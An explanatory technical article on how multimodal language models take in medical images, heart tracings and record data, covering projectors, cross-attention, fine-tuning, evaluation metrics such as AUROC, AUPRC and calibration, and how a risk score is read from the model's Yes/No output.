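# Multimodal language models that map medical images and signals into a text model, and their use for clinical prediction

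## Language models, medical data and clinical prediction

A multimodal language model accepts text and other kinds of data, or modalities. In general use these include photographs and sound, and in medicine they include X-rays, heart tracings and tables of laboratory values. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, handled both text and images, and several medically adapted versions followed (AlSaad, Abd-alrazaq and colleagues, 2024, *Multimodal Large Language Models in Health Care*). Developers first used such models mostly to draft radiology reports and answer questions about scans. A more ambitious use is clinical prediction, estimating the probability that a patient has a condition or will have some outcome, such as death in hospital. Doctors had effective statistical models for this long before language models existed, so a language model has to outperform them.

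### How a language model works

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write text, the model picks one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

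A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. Training adjusts the embeddings so that tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings, as LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* explains. A note of 500 tokens therefore enters the network as a grid of 500 rows. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes how a series of layers transforms the rows and the model uses the last row to score every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

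After the lookup, the layers handle only rows of numbers, so they can process a row from an X-ray in the same way as a row from the word "cough", provided it has the right length. This does not guarantee that they can do anything sensible with it.

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous body of text. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, so a probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82 and a probability of 0.08 gives 2.53. Training changes the weights slightly at each step to lower the average penalty. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

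Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset and may change all of the weights or only some. Weights that the developers keep fixed are called frozen. Prompting changes no weights. Instead, the user describes the task in the input, either without examples (zero-shot) or with a few solved examples (few-shot).

An encoder is a network that outputs embeddings instead of predicting the next word. An image encoder typically cuts the picture into patches and produces one embedding for each. AlSaad and colleagues describe two general-purpose systems that connect an encoder to a language model: Flamingo, which links a frozen image encoder to the model through extra layers, and LLaVA, which uses a small network called a projector to map image features into the space of word embeddings. Numerical data can also be given to a language model without an encoder, by writing the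 values out as text.

The next-token probabilities of such a model can be turned into a risk score. Jurafsky and Martin classify a sentence as positive or negative by comparing the probabilities of those two words as the next token. The same method works for the question "Will this patient die in hospital?" If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.24, then "yes" has 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20 of the total. This is a usable score, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that 20 in 100 patients who score 0.20 will die in hospital.

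### What a hospital record holds

Much of the research uses one database, MIMIC-IV, which contains de-identified electronic health records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for 2008 to 2019. It covers 431,231 hospital stays and 73,181 intensive care stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*).

The parts of such a record differ greatly in size. A potassium result is one number with a time and a unit. A standard ten-second, 12-lead electrocardiogram sampled 500 times a second has 60,000 numbers. The chest X-ray collection that *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications* joins to MIMIC-IV has 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations. Continuous bedside recordings (waveforms) are even larger. *WAVES*, a dataset from a children's hospital at Stanford, contains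 10.6 million hours of recordings from 50,364 hospital encounters, an average of about 210 hours each.

They also differ in when they are recorded. Laboratory values appear throughout a hospital stay, whenever someone orders a test. In MIMIC-IV, frequent vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, temperature) are available only for time in intensive care, and even there, how often staff record them depends on the treatment. Johnson and colleagues plot one patient whose temperature readings cluster at the start of the intensive care stay, because staff were actively managing the patient's temperature.

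Notes and diagnosis codes are harder to use for prediction because they are recorded late. A discharge summary describes the whole stay in retrospect. Trained coders assign the diagnosis codes after reviewing the signed notes, largely for billing. A model that predicts death in hospital from the discharge summary has the outcome in its input, an error known as leakage. To avoid this, *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) restricts the MIMIC-IV notes to a few fields that describe the patient before admission.

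Much of the data is also missing. *MuteBench* (2026), a test suite for models that combine signals, separates two cases: a whole modality is missing, or a signal has gaps in it. The first case is the usual one. According to *MoE-Health* (2025), only 37.4% of MIMIC-IV admissions have every modality that its predictor uses. Which data are missing also depends on the patient's condition. A doctor orders a chest X-ray because something seems wrong with the chest, so the existence of the image is informative in itself. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) uses this information by giving its model indicators of which data are available. This may improve the prediction, but the model also partly learns the habits of the staff at one hospital.

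### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

In image question answering, a model answers a question about what an image shows. For example, one could ask it whether a breathless patient's chest X-ray shows fluid around the left lung. A radiologist can check the answer from the X-ray alone.

One could also ask whether the patient has heart failure, which is a question of diagnosis. The condition is present or absent now, but the X-ray is only part of the evidence, and other tests determine whether the patient has it.

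Or one could ask whether the patient will be dead 90 days after leaving hospital. No amount of looking at the film settles that, since the answer does not exist yet and depends partly on what the doctors do next. This is prediction of a future outcome, or prognosis. (Clinical prediction, as statisticians use the term, covers both diagnosis and prognosis, as long as the model gives a probability.)

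Question answering and diagnosis can have opposite correct answers for the same input. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, mention a model for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often comes and goes, from tracings recorded while the heart was beating normally. The correct answer to "does this tracing show atrial fibrillation?" is no, but a diagnostic model may rightly give the same patient a high probability of having the disease.

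A prognostic task must also specify when the prediction is made and how far ahead it looks. *Causal Representation Learning* follows 20,000 adults who left hospital alive, and predicts readmission within 30 days, admission to intensive care within 90 days and death within 90 days. It can use the discharge summary because it makes its predictions at discharge. Using the same summary to predict death during the stay would be data leakage.

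High marks on image questions do not establish that a model can predict outcomes. A model might name every finding on an image correctly and still add nothing to what the patient's age and blood tests already show about survival. Question-answering benchmarks also count right answers, whereas a risk prediction has to give a sensible number for each patient. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Multimodality*, consider these benchmarks generally a poor fit for real diagnosis and prone to leakage of test material into training data. This argument rests on how the tasks are built, and the two abilities may well be correlated to some degree, so the predictions themselves need to be tested.

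### Scoring predicted risks: AUROC, AUPRC and calibration

Suppose a model gives ten patients these risks of death, in percent: 60, 40, 30, 20, 15, 12, 10, 6, 4 and 3. The patients with risks of 60 and 20 percent die, and the other eight survive.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. With two deaths and eight survivors, there are 16 pairs to compare. The patient who died with a score of 60 ranks above all eight survivors, and the one with a score of 20 ranks above six, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

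AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of all deaths that the model flags. The first death in the list is at position 1, where precision is 1/1, and the second is at position 4, where precision is 2/4. The average of these two precision values, 0.75, is the usual estimate of AUPRC.

Replacing each survivor with ten identical ones makes death rarer without changing how well the model ranks patients. AUROC is still 0.875, but 20 survivors now rank above the second death, so precision at that death falls to 2/22 and AUPRC drops to 0.55.

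If a model's mortality scores are unrelated to the outcome, the patients it flags die at the same rate as the whole population, on average. Its precision therefore equals that rate at every level of recall, and so does its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives this baseline as P / (P + N), where P and N are the numbers of patients with and without the outcome. With one positive for every ten negatives, the baseline is 0.09. In MIMIC-IV, 2.1% of hospital stays and 11.6% of intensive care stays end in death in hospital, so an AUPRC of 0.10 would be nearly five times the chance level for hospital stays but below it for intensive care stays.

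Researchers disagree about which of the two to prefer for rare outcomes. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour the precision-recall plot, since an impressive-looking ROC curve can hide the fact that most alarms are false. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is better when outcomes are rare. They rewrite both measures in terms of the false positive rate FPR(t), the share of survivors who score above a threshold t, where t runs over the scores of the patients who had the outcome:

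$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{no outcome}) \cdot \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

Precision is calculated only among patients who score above a threshold. Few patients score above a high threshold, so AUPRC penalises a false alarm at the top of the list much more than one further down, while AUROC penalises them equally. The choice between the two metrics depends on whether mistakes at the top of the list matter most, not on how rare the outcome is. McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, AUPRC favours improvements in patient groups where the outcome is more common. An AUPRC means little without the outcome's frequency, and AUPRCs from different patient populations are not comparable.

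Both measures depend only on the order of the patients, not on the size of the risks. If every risk in the example is halved, to 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 7.5% and so on, the order stays the same, so AUROC is still 0.875 and AUPRC is still 0.75. The original risks add up to 200%, or two expected deaths, which matches the two patients who died. The halved risks add up to only one expected death. If the hospital gives extra monitoring to everyone at 20% or above, the original model flags four patients, including both who died, while the halved one flags two patients, only one of whom died.

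Halving the predicted risks destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the event. Comparing the average predicted risk with the overall event rate, as in the example, is only the crudest check. Checking calibration across the whole range of risks takes far more data. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

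Their paper describes two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that were tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The models had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011. Someone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked NICE Framingham.

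Poor calibration can be fixed. If a model predicts half the true risk for every patient, doubling its predictions makes them accurate, although someone must first collect local outcomes to learn that doubling is the right correction. Rescaling does not fix a model that ranks patients poorly.

### Why one model, and what it competes with

Clinicians listen to the patient, read the file, look at the images and follow the laboratory results over time, and AlSaad and colleagues argue that a text-only model cannot cover that process. Buess, Keicher and colleagues (2025), in *From large language models to multimodal AI*, likewise present combining data types in one model as a way to support more comprehensive decisions. A single model could also save money, because a hospital could ask it about death, readmission and pneumonia instead of building and maintaining three predictors.

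Gradient-boosted trees are the usual alternative to language models for tables of numbers. A decision tree sorts patients through questions about single values, such as whether lactate is above 4 or age above 80. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each new one to the remaining errors, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost, which McDermott and colleagues used in their experiments, is a common implementation. These models take little computation to train, but they need each patient's data in a single row, so someone must first reduce two days of heart rates to a minimum, a maximum and a last value. They also cannot take a raw image or a note as input.

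A fusion model is a predictor for one task, with a separate encoder for each modality and a trained part that combines their outputs. The single-modality comparison models in *MoE-Health* are a recurrent network for measurements over time, the image network DenseNet-121 for chest X-rays, and the text encoder ClinicalBERT for notes. Early fusion joins the features from each source before passing them to a shared predictor. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each modality and then combines the predictions. Joint fusion trains the encoders and the predictor together. All three need labelled patients for every new outcome and a way to handle missing X-rays.

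Language models look most promising where labels are scarce. Niu and colleagues cite studies in which language models given only a few examples predicted death, length of stay and readmission from structured records better than traditional machine learning did. This advantage should shrink with tens of thousands of labelled stays, as in MIMIC-IV, because the trees and fusion models then have ample data to learn from.

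## How images, signals and records are fed to a language model

A language model's layers accept fixed-length rows of numbers, but X-rays, heart tracings and tables of blood results don't come in that form. Developers can write the data out as text and let the model's own lookup table convert the text into rows, or they can train extra parts that convert the data directly. Some designs instead connect images to the model through additional layers, without adding them to the sequence of rows. All of these methods feed the data into one pretrained language model, called the text backbone. The choice of method depends heavily on how many numbers the data contains.

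### Writing the values out as text

Text serialisation means writing structured data as text. *UniPACT* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for 13 values per patient (three demographic values, three body measurements and seven vital signs). Templates turn the values into phrases such as "temperature 36.1, heartrate 88.0, resprate 16.0", which the model splits into tokens like any other text. Text serialisation needs no new model components and no training.

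An intensive care unit that records 13 vital signs every hour for 48 hours produces 13 × 48 = 624 numbers. Written with a name and a unit, each number takes roughly seven tokens, or about 4,400 in total. A table that names each vital sign only once needs perhaps three tokens per number, or about 1,900 in total. The exact count depends on how the model splits up digits. At three tokens each, the 60,000 numbers of a ten-second, 12-lead heart tracing would take 180,000 tokens. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives an input limit of 128,000 tokens for Google's open medical model, so the vital signs would fit easily but the tracing would not.

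Some other models accept longer inputs, but length is probably not the only problem. Internet text contains many sentences about high potassium but few long lists of voltages with explanations, so a model has little chance to learn during pretraining what a heartbeat looks like in that form.

One workaround is to give the language model a text description of the tracing, such as the written report. Tang and colleagues object that this discards the waveform patterns that experts rely on, and Niu and colleagues make the same point about converting other modalities into text. For example, the model that detects atrial fibrillation uses tracings of a normal heartbeat. A report on such a tracing would describe the rhythm as normal and omit the information the model could have used.

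Tables lose less information, but they still lose some. An hourly table can miss a heart rate that jumps to 160 for ten minutes, and someone has to choose which values to include. The model also receives "36.1" as a few separate tokens, so it must have learned from text that 36.1 is close to 36.2 and far from 41.

Serialisation works with any language model, including commercial ones that a hospital can use only through a company's interface. The other routes need access to the model's internal embeddings, and usually to its weights.

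### An encoder and a projector

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, a model built from two existing ones, the image encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna. CLIP's training on captioned pictures moved each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. In the later version LLaVA-1.5, the encoder cuts an image of 336 × 336 pixels into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch.

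Vicuna needs vectors of 4,096 numbers, so something has to convert them. In the original LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix W:

$$h_i = W z_i$$

Here z_i is the encoder's vector for patch i and h_i is the converted vector. W has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, about 4.2 million weights, and the same W converts every patch. LLaVA-1.5 replaced it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with two matrices:

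$$p_i = W_2\,\phi(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2$$

W₁ expands the vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, and W₂ keeps it at 4,096. The function φ, called GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. This projector has about 21 million weights. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that LLaVA had better multimodal abilities with it than with a single-matrix projector.

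The next step is to put the image vectors and the text vectors into one sequence. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write this as

$$x = [\,p_1, \dots, p_{T_v},\ e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}\,]$$

where the p's are the projected image vectors and the e's are the embeddings of the text tokens. With 576 image vectors and a question of 40 tokens, the text backbone receives 616 rows of 4,096 numbers. A projected vector does not have to match any word in the model's vocabulary. It only has to be a row that the layers can process usefully.

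Images and text can alternate in the sequence. *Attention Consistent Longitudinal Medical Visual Question Answering Guided by Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that compares two chest X-rays of the same patient. Its input sequence contains the vectors of the main X-ray, then those of the earlier reference X-ray, then the question. Special tokens mark where each image, the question and the answer begin.

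Heart tracings go through the same steps. In UniPACT, a pretrained encoder takes the tracing as a grid of 5,000 time steps by 12 leads and outputs a sequence of N vectors, and a two-layer MLP converts them to the length that the text backbone needs. The full input is

$$H_{\text{input}} = [\,H'_{\text{ecg}},\ H_{\text{prompt}},\ H_{\text{question}}\,]$$

The first part of the input is the projected tracing, the second contains the 13 serialised values and the instructions, and the third is the question. UniPACT therefore uses both routes, each for the kind of data it suits. An encoder that produced one vector for every tenth of a second would turn the tracing's 60,000 numbers into 100 rows.

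An image can lose information before it reaches the projector. Shrinking an X-ray from 2,500 pixels wide to 336 merges about seven pixels into one in each direction, which could erase a hairline fracture. The encoder then keeps the features that were useful in its training, and CLIP's training favours the kinds of things people mention in captions. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training a medical encoder through the language model, by having the combined system write radiology reports. This suits the encoder to its later job, but the paper also warns that report writing favours high-level meaning and may suppress local detail that the report doesn't need. Losing that detail could make prognosis less accurate, because a feature may predict death even if no radiologist has ever written it down.

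### Projectors that compress

LLaVA's projector outputs as many vectors as it receives. This becomes expensive when there are many images. A CT scan of 85 slices at 576 vectors each would fill 48,960 positions, so many developers use a projector that outputs fewer vectors. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, list the sizes for three open models:

| Model | Vectors from the encoder | Vectors after the projector | Numbers per image, before and after | Projector weights |
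|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 589,824 → 2,359,296 | 21 million |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 663,552 → 262,144 | 743 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 737,280 → 516,096 | 45 million |

Qwen2.5-VL joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end, which gives 4 × 1,280 = 5,120 numbers, and an MLP reduces them to 3,584. Each output vector therefore still corresponds to a particular region of the image.

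Idefics2 uses attention, the operation by which one row in a network takes in information from others. Take a vector q, called a query, and the image vectors z₁ to z₅₇₆. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output is a weighted average:

$$\text{out}(q) = \sum_{i} a_i\, V z_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot K z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot K z_j)}$$

The matrices K and V are learned in training. The weights a_i add up to 1, and a patch gets a large weight if its vector, after multiplication by K, points in a similar direction to q. Idefics2 has 64 queries, also learned in training, and each produces one output vector. An output vector can draw on any part of the image and need not correspond to a particular location.

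The best-known early version is the Q-Former, which *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) placed between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. It uses 32 queries of 768 numbers each to reduce the encoder's 257 × 1,024 grid to 32 × 768, almost 11 times fewer numbers. A final matrix then converts the 32 vectors to the length the language model needs.

The table shows what each projector could keep in principle. LLaVA's projector could keep everything the encoder produced, since it maps each vector to a longer one. The projectors of Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL output fewer numbers than they receive, so they cannot keep everything, and training determines what they lose. Li and colleagues' measurements of LLaVA show that a projector can fail to preserve the structure of the encoder's output even when it has room for all of it.

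A projector that compresses the image also does so without using the question. In Idefics2, the same 64 vectors must be used to answer both "is there fluid around the left lung?" and "will this patient be readmitted?" If most training questions were of the first kind, the projector may discard details that matter only for the second.

### Which weights the training changes

The first system of this kind was Frozen, from 2021. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, took a language model with 7 billion weights and kept all of them fixed. They trained only an image encoder, which turned each picture into two vectors placed in front of the text. The training data were about three million pictures with captions, and the loss was the usual one for language models, summed over the tokens of the caption:

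$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ \text{image})$$

Here y_t is the caption's t-th token and y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it. Training keeps the language model's weights fixed but uses them to calculate how a small change in each image vector would change the caption's probability. It then adjusts the encoder to make the caption more probable.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also tested the system without freezing the language model, using questions about everyday photographs and giving no examples. The frozen version answered 29.5% correctly. When they fine-tuned the language model along with the encoder, the score fell to 24.0%, and a system trained from scratch on the captions scored 0. The three million captions contained far less text than the language model had learned from, so changing its weights did more harm than good. A version trained on blacked-out pictures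 still scored 26.2%, so most of the frozen version's score came from the language model guessing plausible answers.

LLaVA is trained in two stages. In the first, the encoder and the language model stay frozen, and only the projector W learns, from 595,000 pictures with captions. Papers call this stage alignment, meaning that the projector makes the image vectors usable by a model trained on text, which is unrelated to aligning an AI system's goals. In the second stage, the encoder stays frozen while the projector and the whole language model learn from 158,000 instructions with answers. The loss has the same form in both stages and covers only the answer tokens, because the model does not need to predict the questions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the instructions and answers from captions and lists of object positions, without giving it the pictures.

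Later work varies the second stage. Developers can update all of the language model's weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and *SVIT* (2023) does both. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of such systems, describes updating only a subset of the language model as the usual practice. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B A$$

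A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million weights. With rank r = 128, B is 4,096 × 128 and A is 128 × 4,096, so training adjusts only about 1.05 million weights, 6% as many. UniPACT uses this rank with α = 256, so it doubles the product BA before adding it to W. It trains only the projector in the first stage, then adds LoRA matrices to both the tracing encoder and the text backbone in the second. The loss is computed only on the answer, "Yes" or "No".

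BLIP-2 keeps its language model frozen throughout and trains its projector, the Q-Former, in two stages. The first stage leaves out the language model and combines three losses. One trains the Q-Former to match each picture with its own caption among many others, another to write the caption, and the third to judge whether a given picture and text belong together. The second stage adds the frozen language model and uses the caption loss given above. Li, Li and colleagues argue that the first stage is needed because the caption loss alone is not enough to connect images to a frozen language model.

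Newer evidence puts the projector stage in a humbler role, at least for LLaVA's design. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, varied the amount of data in the first stage and then gave every model the same second stage. With only 10 to 20% of the usual 558,000 pictures, the models already had most of the benefit. The team then skipped the first stage and computed a projector directly:

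$$W_1 = V_t\,\text{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right) V_s^{\top}, \qquad b_1 = \mu_t - W_1 \mu_s$$

The subscript s stands for the image vectors and t for the word embeddings. Each μ is an average, each V contains the main directions in which the vectors vary, and each σ gives the spread along those directions. The formula shifts and stretches the image vectors until they have the same centre and spread as the word embeddings. It doesn't use any information about which image goes with which word. Yet after the second stage, models that started from this projector reached 96% to 106% of the score of the fully trained ones, across seven combinations of encoder and language model. Models that started from a random projector reached 82% to about 100%.

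So the first stage mostly puts the image vectors in the right general region, and the model learns what they mean in the second stage. This is encouraging for medicine, where pairs of images and text are scarce. If the result carries over, 56,000 to 112,000 pairs would be enough, and the MIMIC-CXR collection alone supplied 231,483 examples for MedGemma. But Gröger and colleagues tested ordinary photographs, documents and charts, not X-rays or heart tracings. The computed projector fell short mainly on reading text and charts, which depend on fine spatial detail, as do many medical findings.

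### Cross-attention

In all the designs so far, image vectors are in the same sequence as the words. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) keeps them out of the text sequence. It first compresses each image to 64 vectors with trained queries, then inserts new layers between the frozen layers of a language model. In a new layer, each text row serves as the query q in the attention formula above, and the image vectors supply the z's. This is called cross-attention because the queries come from one modality and the vectors they draw on come from another.

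New layers with random weights would wreck a working language model, so Alayrac and colleagues put a gate on each one:

$$h \leftarrow h + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot \text{CrossAttention}(h, \text{image})$$

Here h is a text row and α is a single trained number that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layer adds nothing at first, so the model behaves exactly like the original text model. Training then opens the gate by moving α away from 0 as far as this improves the model's predictions. The feed-forward part after each cross-attention has its own gate.

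The training loss is again the negative log probability of the text, summed over several datasets with a different weight for each. The data included 43 million web pages with their images in place and 1.8 billion images with short descriptions. The largest version had about 10.2 billion trainable parameters, compared with 188 million in BLIP-2, but BLIP-2 scored higher on a standard test of questions about photographs (65.0% against 56.3%, without examples).

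Cross-attention saves computation in the text layers. For a question of 100 tokens and an image of 576 vectors, attention over the joined sequence covers up to 676 × 676, or about 457,000, pairs of rows in each layer. Cross-attention uses 100 × 100 pairs within the text and 100 × 576 between text and image, 67,600 in all. The saving grows with longer series of scans.

The drawback is that images affect the result only through the text rows. Flamingo also lets each text row draw directly only on the image immediately before it. Alayrac and colleagues found that this worked better than letting each row draw on all the earlier images, and it let a model trained on at most five images per sequence use up to 32. But to compare this week's X-ray with last week's, the model has to rely on what the text rows after the first image stored about it. This looks like a weakness for questions about change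 over time, although Flamingo's tests included no such medical task.

Many developers prefer the joined sequence, but some models still use cross-attention. Meta's Llama 3.2 does, and *ViCA* (2026) adds it to LLaVA's design, where text rows attend to the image vectors in selected layers. ViCA follows the LLaVA-1.5 training recipe, which uses 558,000 captioned pictures for the projector and then 665,000 instructions for the rest.

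### Discrete image tokens, and training on everything from the start

The vectors from a projector are not tokens in the strict sense, since they do not come from a fixed list. Some models make real tokens out of images. They keep a codebook, a trained list of vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, and replace each patch vector z with the nearest entry:

$$k = \arg\min_{j} \lVert z - c_j \rVert$$

The number k then works like a word in the vocabulary. Such tokens are attractive mainly because the model can also predict them, and a decoder can turn the predictions back into a picture, so one model can both interpret and produce images. *Sage-Med* (2026) compares its own model with 77 others, including two medical models that do both, HealthGPT and UniMedVL. Not all such combined models use a codebook for the images they interpret.

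Rounding to a codebook loses a lot of information. With 8,192 entries, each token can carry at most 13 bits, so 576 tokens carry under one kilobyte, while the encoder's original vectors, stored at 16 bits per number, take more than a megabyte. Much of that megabyte is redundant, but rounding still replaces a faint shadow that lies between two codebook entries with one of them. Risk prediction doesn't require generating images, so this method offers it little beyond a uniform format.

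A developer can also train one network on several modalities from the beginning, instead of starting with a finished language model. BiomedGPT is a medical example. According to Niu and colleagues' review, such models can perform very well but need large and varied datasets. In the Frozen experiments, a system trained from scratch on three million captions scored 0, which illustrates the effect of too little data. Hospitals rarely have nearly enough. Developers also can't swap in a better language model later, as they can when the parts are separate.

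### What medical models use now

LLaVA's design spread widely, and it must have helped that training takes little compute. Training LLaVA-1.5 took about 6 hours for the first stage and 20 for the second on eight graphics processors. Gröger and colleagues list Molmo, InternVL and the Qwen-VL series among the models that follow the same two-stage pattern.

Most medical developers now start from a general model that already accepts images. Google based MedGemma on Gemma 3, whose image encoder, SigLIP, has about 400 million parameters and takes images of 896 × 896 pixels. The team first fine-tuned the encoder on over 33 million medical images with text, about 32.6 million of which were patches of pathology microscope slides. They gave medical data a weight of only 2% in the training mixture and used SigLIP's original data for the rest, so that the encoder would keep its general abilities. The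 language model then needed further training to work with the changed encoder, with medical images weighted at 10%.

MedGemma then went through distillation, in which it learned to match the output probabilities of a larger model, and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well. The team found that, for images, reinforcement learning generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers.

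Golden and Mahvar (2026) announced the successor, MedGemma 1.5, which has 4 billion weights, on January 13, 2026, in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developers froze the medical encoder and trained only the language model further. The encoder accepts only flat colour images, so a CT or MRI scan enters as a series of slices. Each slice becomes 256 vectors, one for every 56 × 56 pixels. The limit is 85 slices (21,760 vectors) for these scans and 126 patches (32,256 vectors) for microscope slides.

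Preparing these images discards much of their data. If a scan has 300 slices, the procedure keeps 85 evenly spaced ones, so it skips more than two-thirds of the slices and can miss a small nodule. CT scanners measure density on a scale of thousands of units, but the encoder was designed for 256 levels per colour. MedGemma 1.5 therefore puts a different range into each colour channel. Red covers −1,024 to 1,024, about 8 units per level, and blue covers only 0 to 80, about 0.3 units per level, which is fine enough to show fresh bleeding in the brain. For a microscope slide, the procedure picks one magnification at random and keeps at most 126 tissue patches, also chosen at random, so a slide with 10,000 patches would lose almost 99% of its area.

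*Sage-Med*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is the newest of the open medical models. It has 35 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It also started from a general model that accepts images, Intern-S2-Preview. The developers first trained it on 83.8 million records of medical images and text and another 28.1 million with more questions and tasks. They then fine-tuned it in three rounds before using reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning, they favoured questions that the model answered correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

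Medical training raised the average score of a general model, Intern-S2-Preview, from 52.2% to 58.3% on 31 public image benchmarks, producing Sage-Med. Even without that training, Intern-S2-Preview beat Hulu-Med, the best earlier open medical model, which averaged 51.0%. The 22 medical models in the comparison scored lower on average than the 29 general ones on 43 of 45 core benchmarks. That comparison is a little unfair because the medical group includes old and small models such as BiomedGPT, which has 182 million weights. But in a closer match, with 3 billion active weights each, the general model Qwen3.5 still led Hulu-Med's 30-billion-weight version by 58.2% to 56.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 71.5%.

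Almost all of these benchmarks test question answering rather than outcome prediction, but they matter for the choice of text backbone. The strongest models are commercial, and a hospital cannot attach its own ECG encoder to them. An open model like MedGemma allows that, which is presumably part of why Tang and colleagues chose it for UniPACT. Larger size also helps more with text than with images. Across ten model families in *Sage-Med*, the largest member beat the smallest by 9.9 points on text questions and 4.3 on image questions.

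For X-rays and CT scans, developers of medical models have largely dropped the stage that trains only a projector, because the general model already comes with one. They still use this stage for heart tracings and other signals, where they have to add an encoder that the general model lacks.

### Reading a risk from the output

Whatever the input route, the risk comes from comparing "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The calculation can start directly from the scores, called logits, that the text backbone gives these two tokens at the position where the answer should begin, by applying softmax to them alone:

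$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})}}$$

If the logit is 1 for "Yes" and 3 for "No", p is 2.72 / (2.72 + 20.09), or about 0.12. Only the difference between the logits affects p, so logits of 11 and 13 would give the same result. The formula on the right is the logistic regression formula, with this difference in place of the weighted sum of risk factors.

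Answers longer than one token are scored in a similar way. For closed questions in Flamingo, Alayrac and colleagues add up the log probabilities of the tokens in each possible answer and compare the totals. Comparing the logits for "Yes" and "No" can mislead, because "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, and because a model may put most of its probability on starting with "The patient", which makes both answers unlikely. UniPACT's prompt therefore instructs the model to answer strictly "Yes" or "No".

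Fine-tuning on outcomes changes what the score means. Suppose that among patients who look alike to the model, a share π die. If the model gives all of them the risk p, its average loss on the answer is

$$-\pi \log p - (1-\pi)\log(1-p)$$

and this is lowest when p = π. Training on real outcomes thus pushes the score towards the observed frequency, at least for patients like those in the training data. A model without such training has no comparable pressure on it. Its 0.12 reflects how sentences of this kind tend to continue in text.

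Developers often train on equal numbers of patients with and without a rare outcome, such as death. The model then learns risks for a population where half the patients die. If the real share is 2.1%, as for hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, adding ln(0.021 / 0.979) = −3.84 to the difference between the logits corrects for this. In the example above, the difference goes from −2 to −5.84, and the risk drops from 12% to 0.3%.

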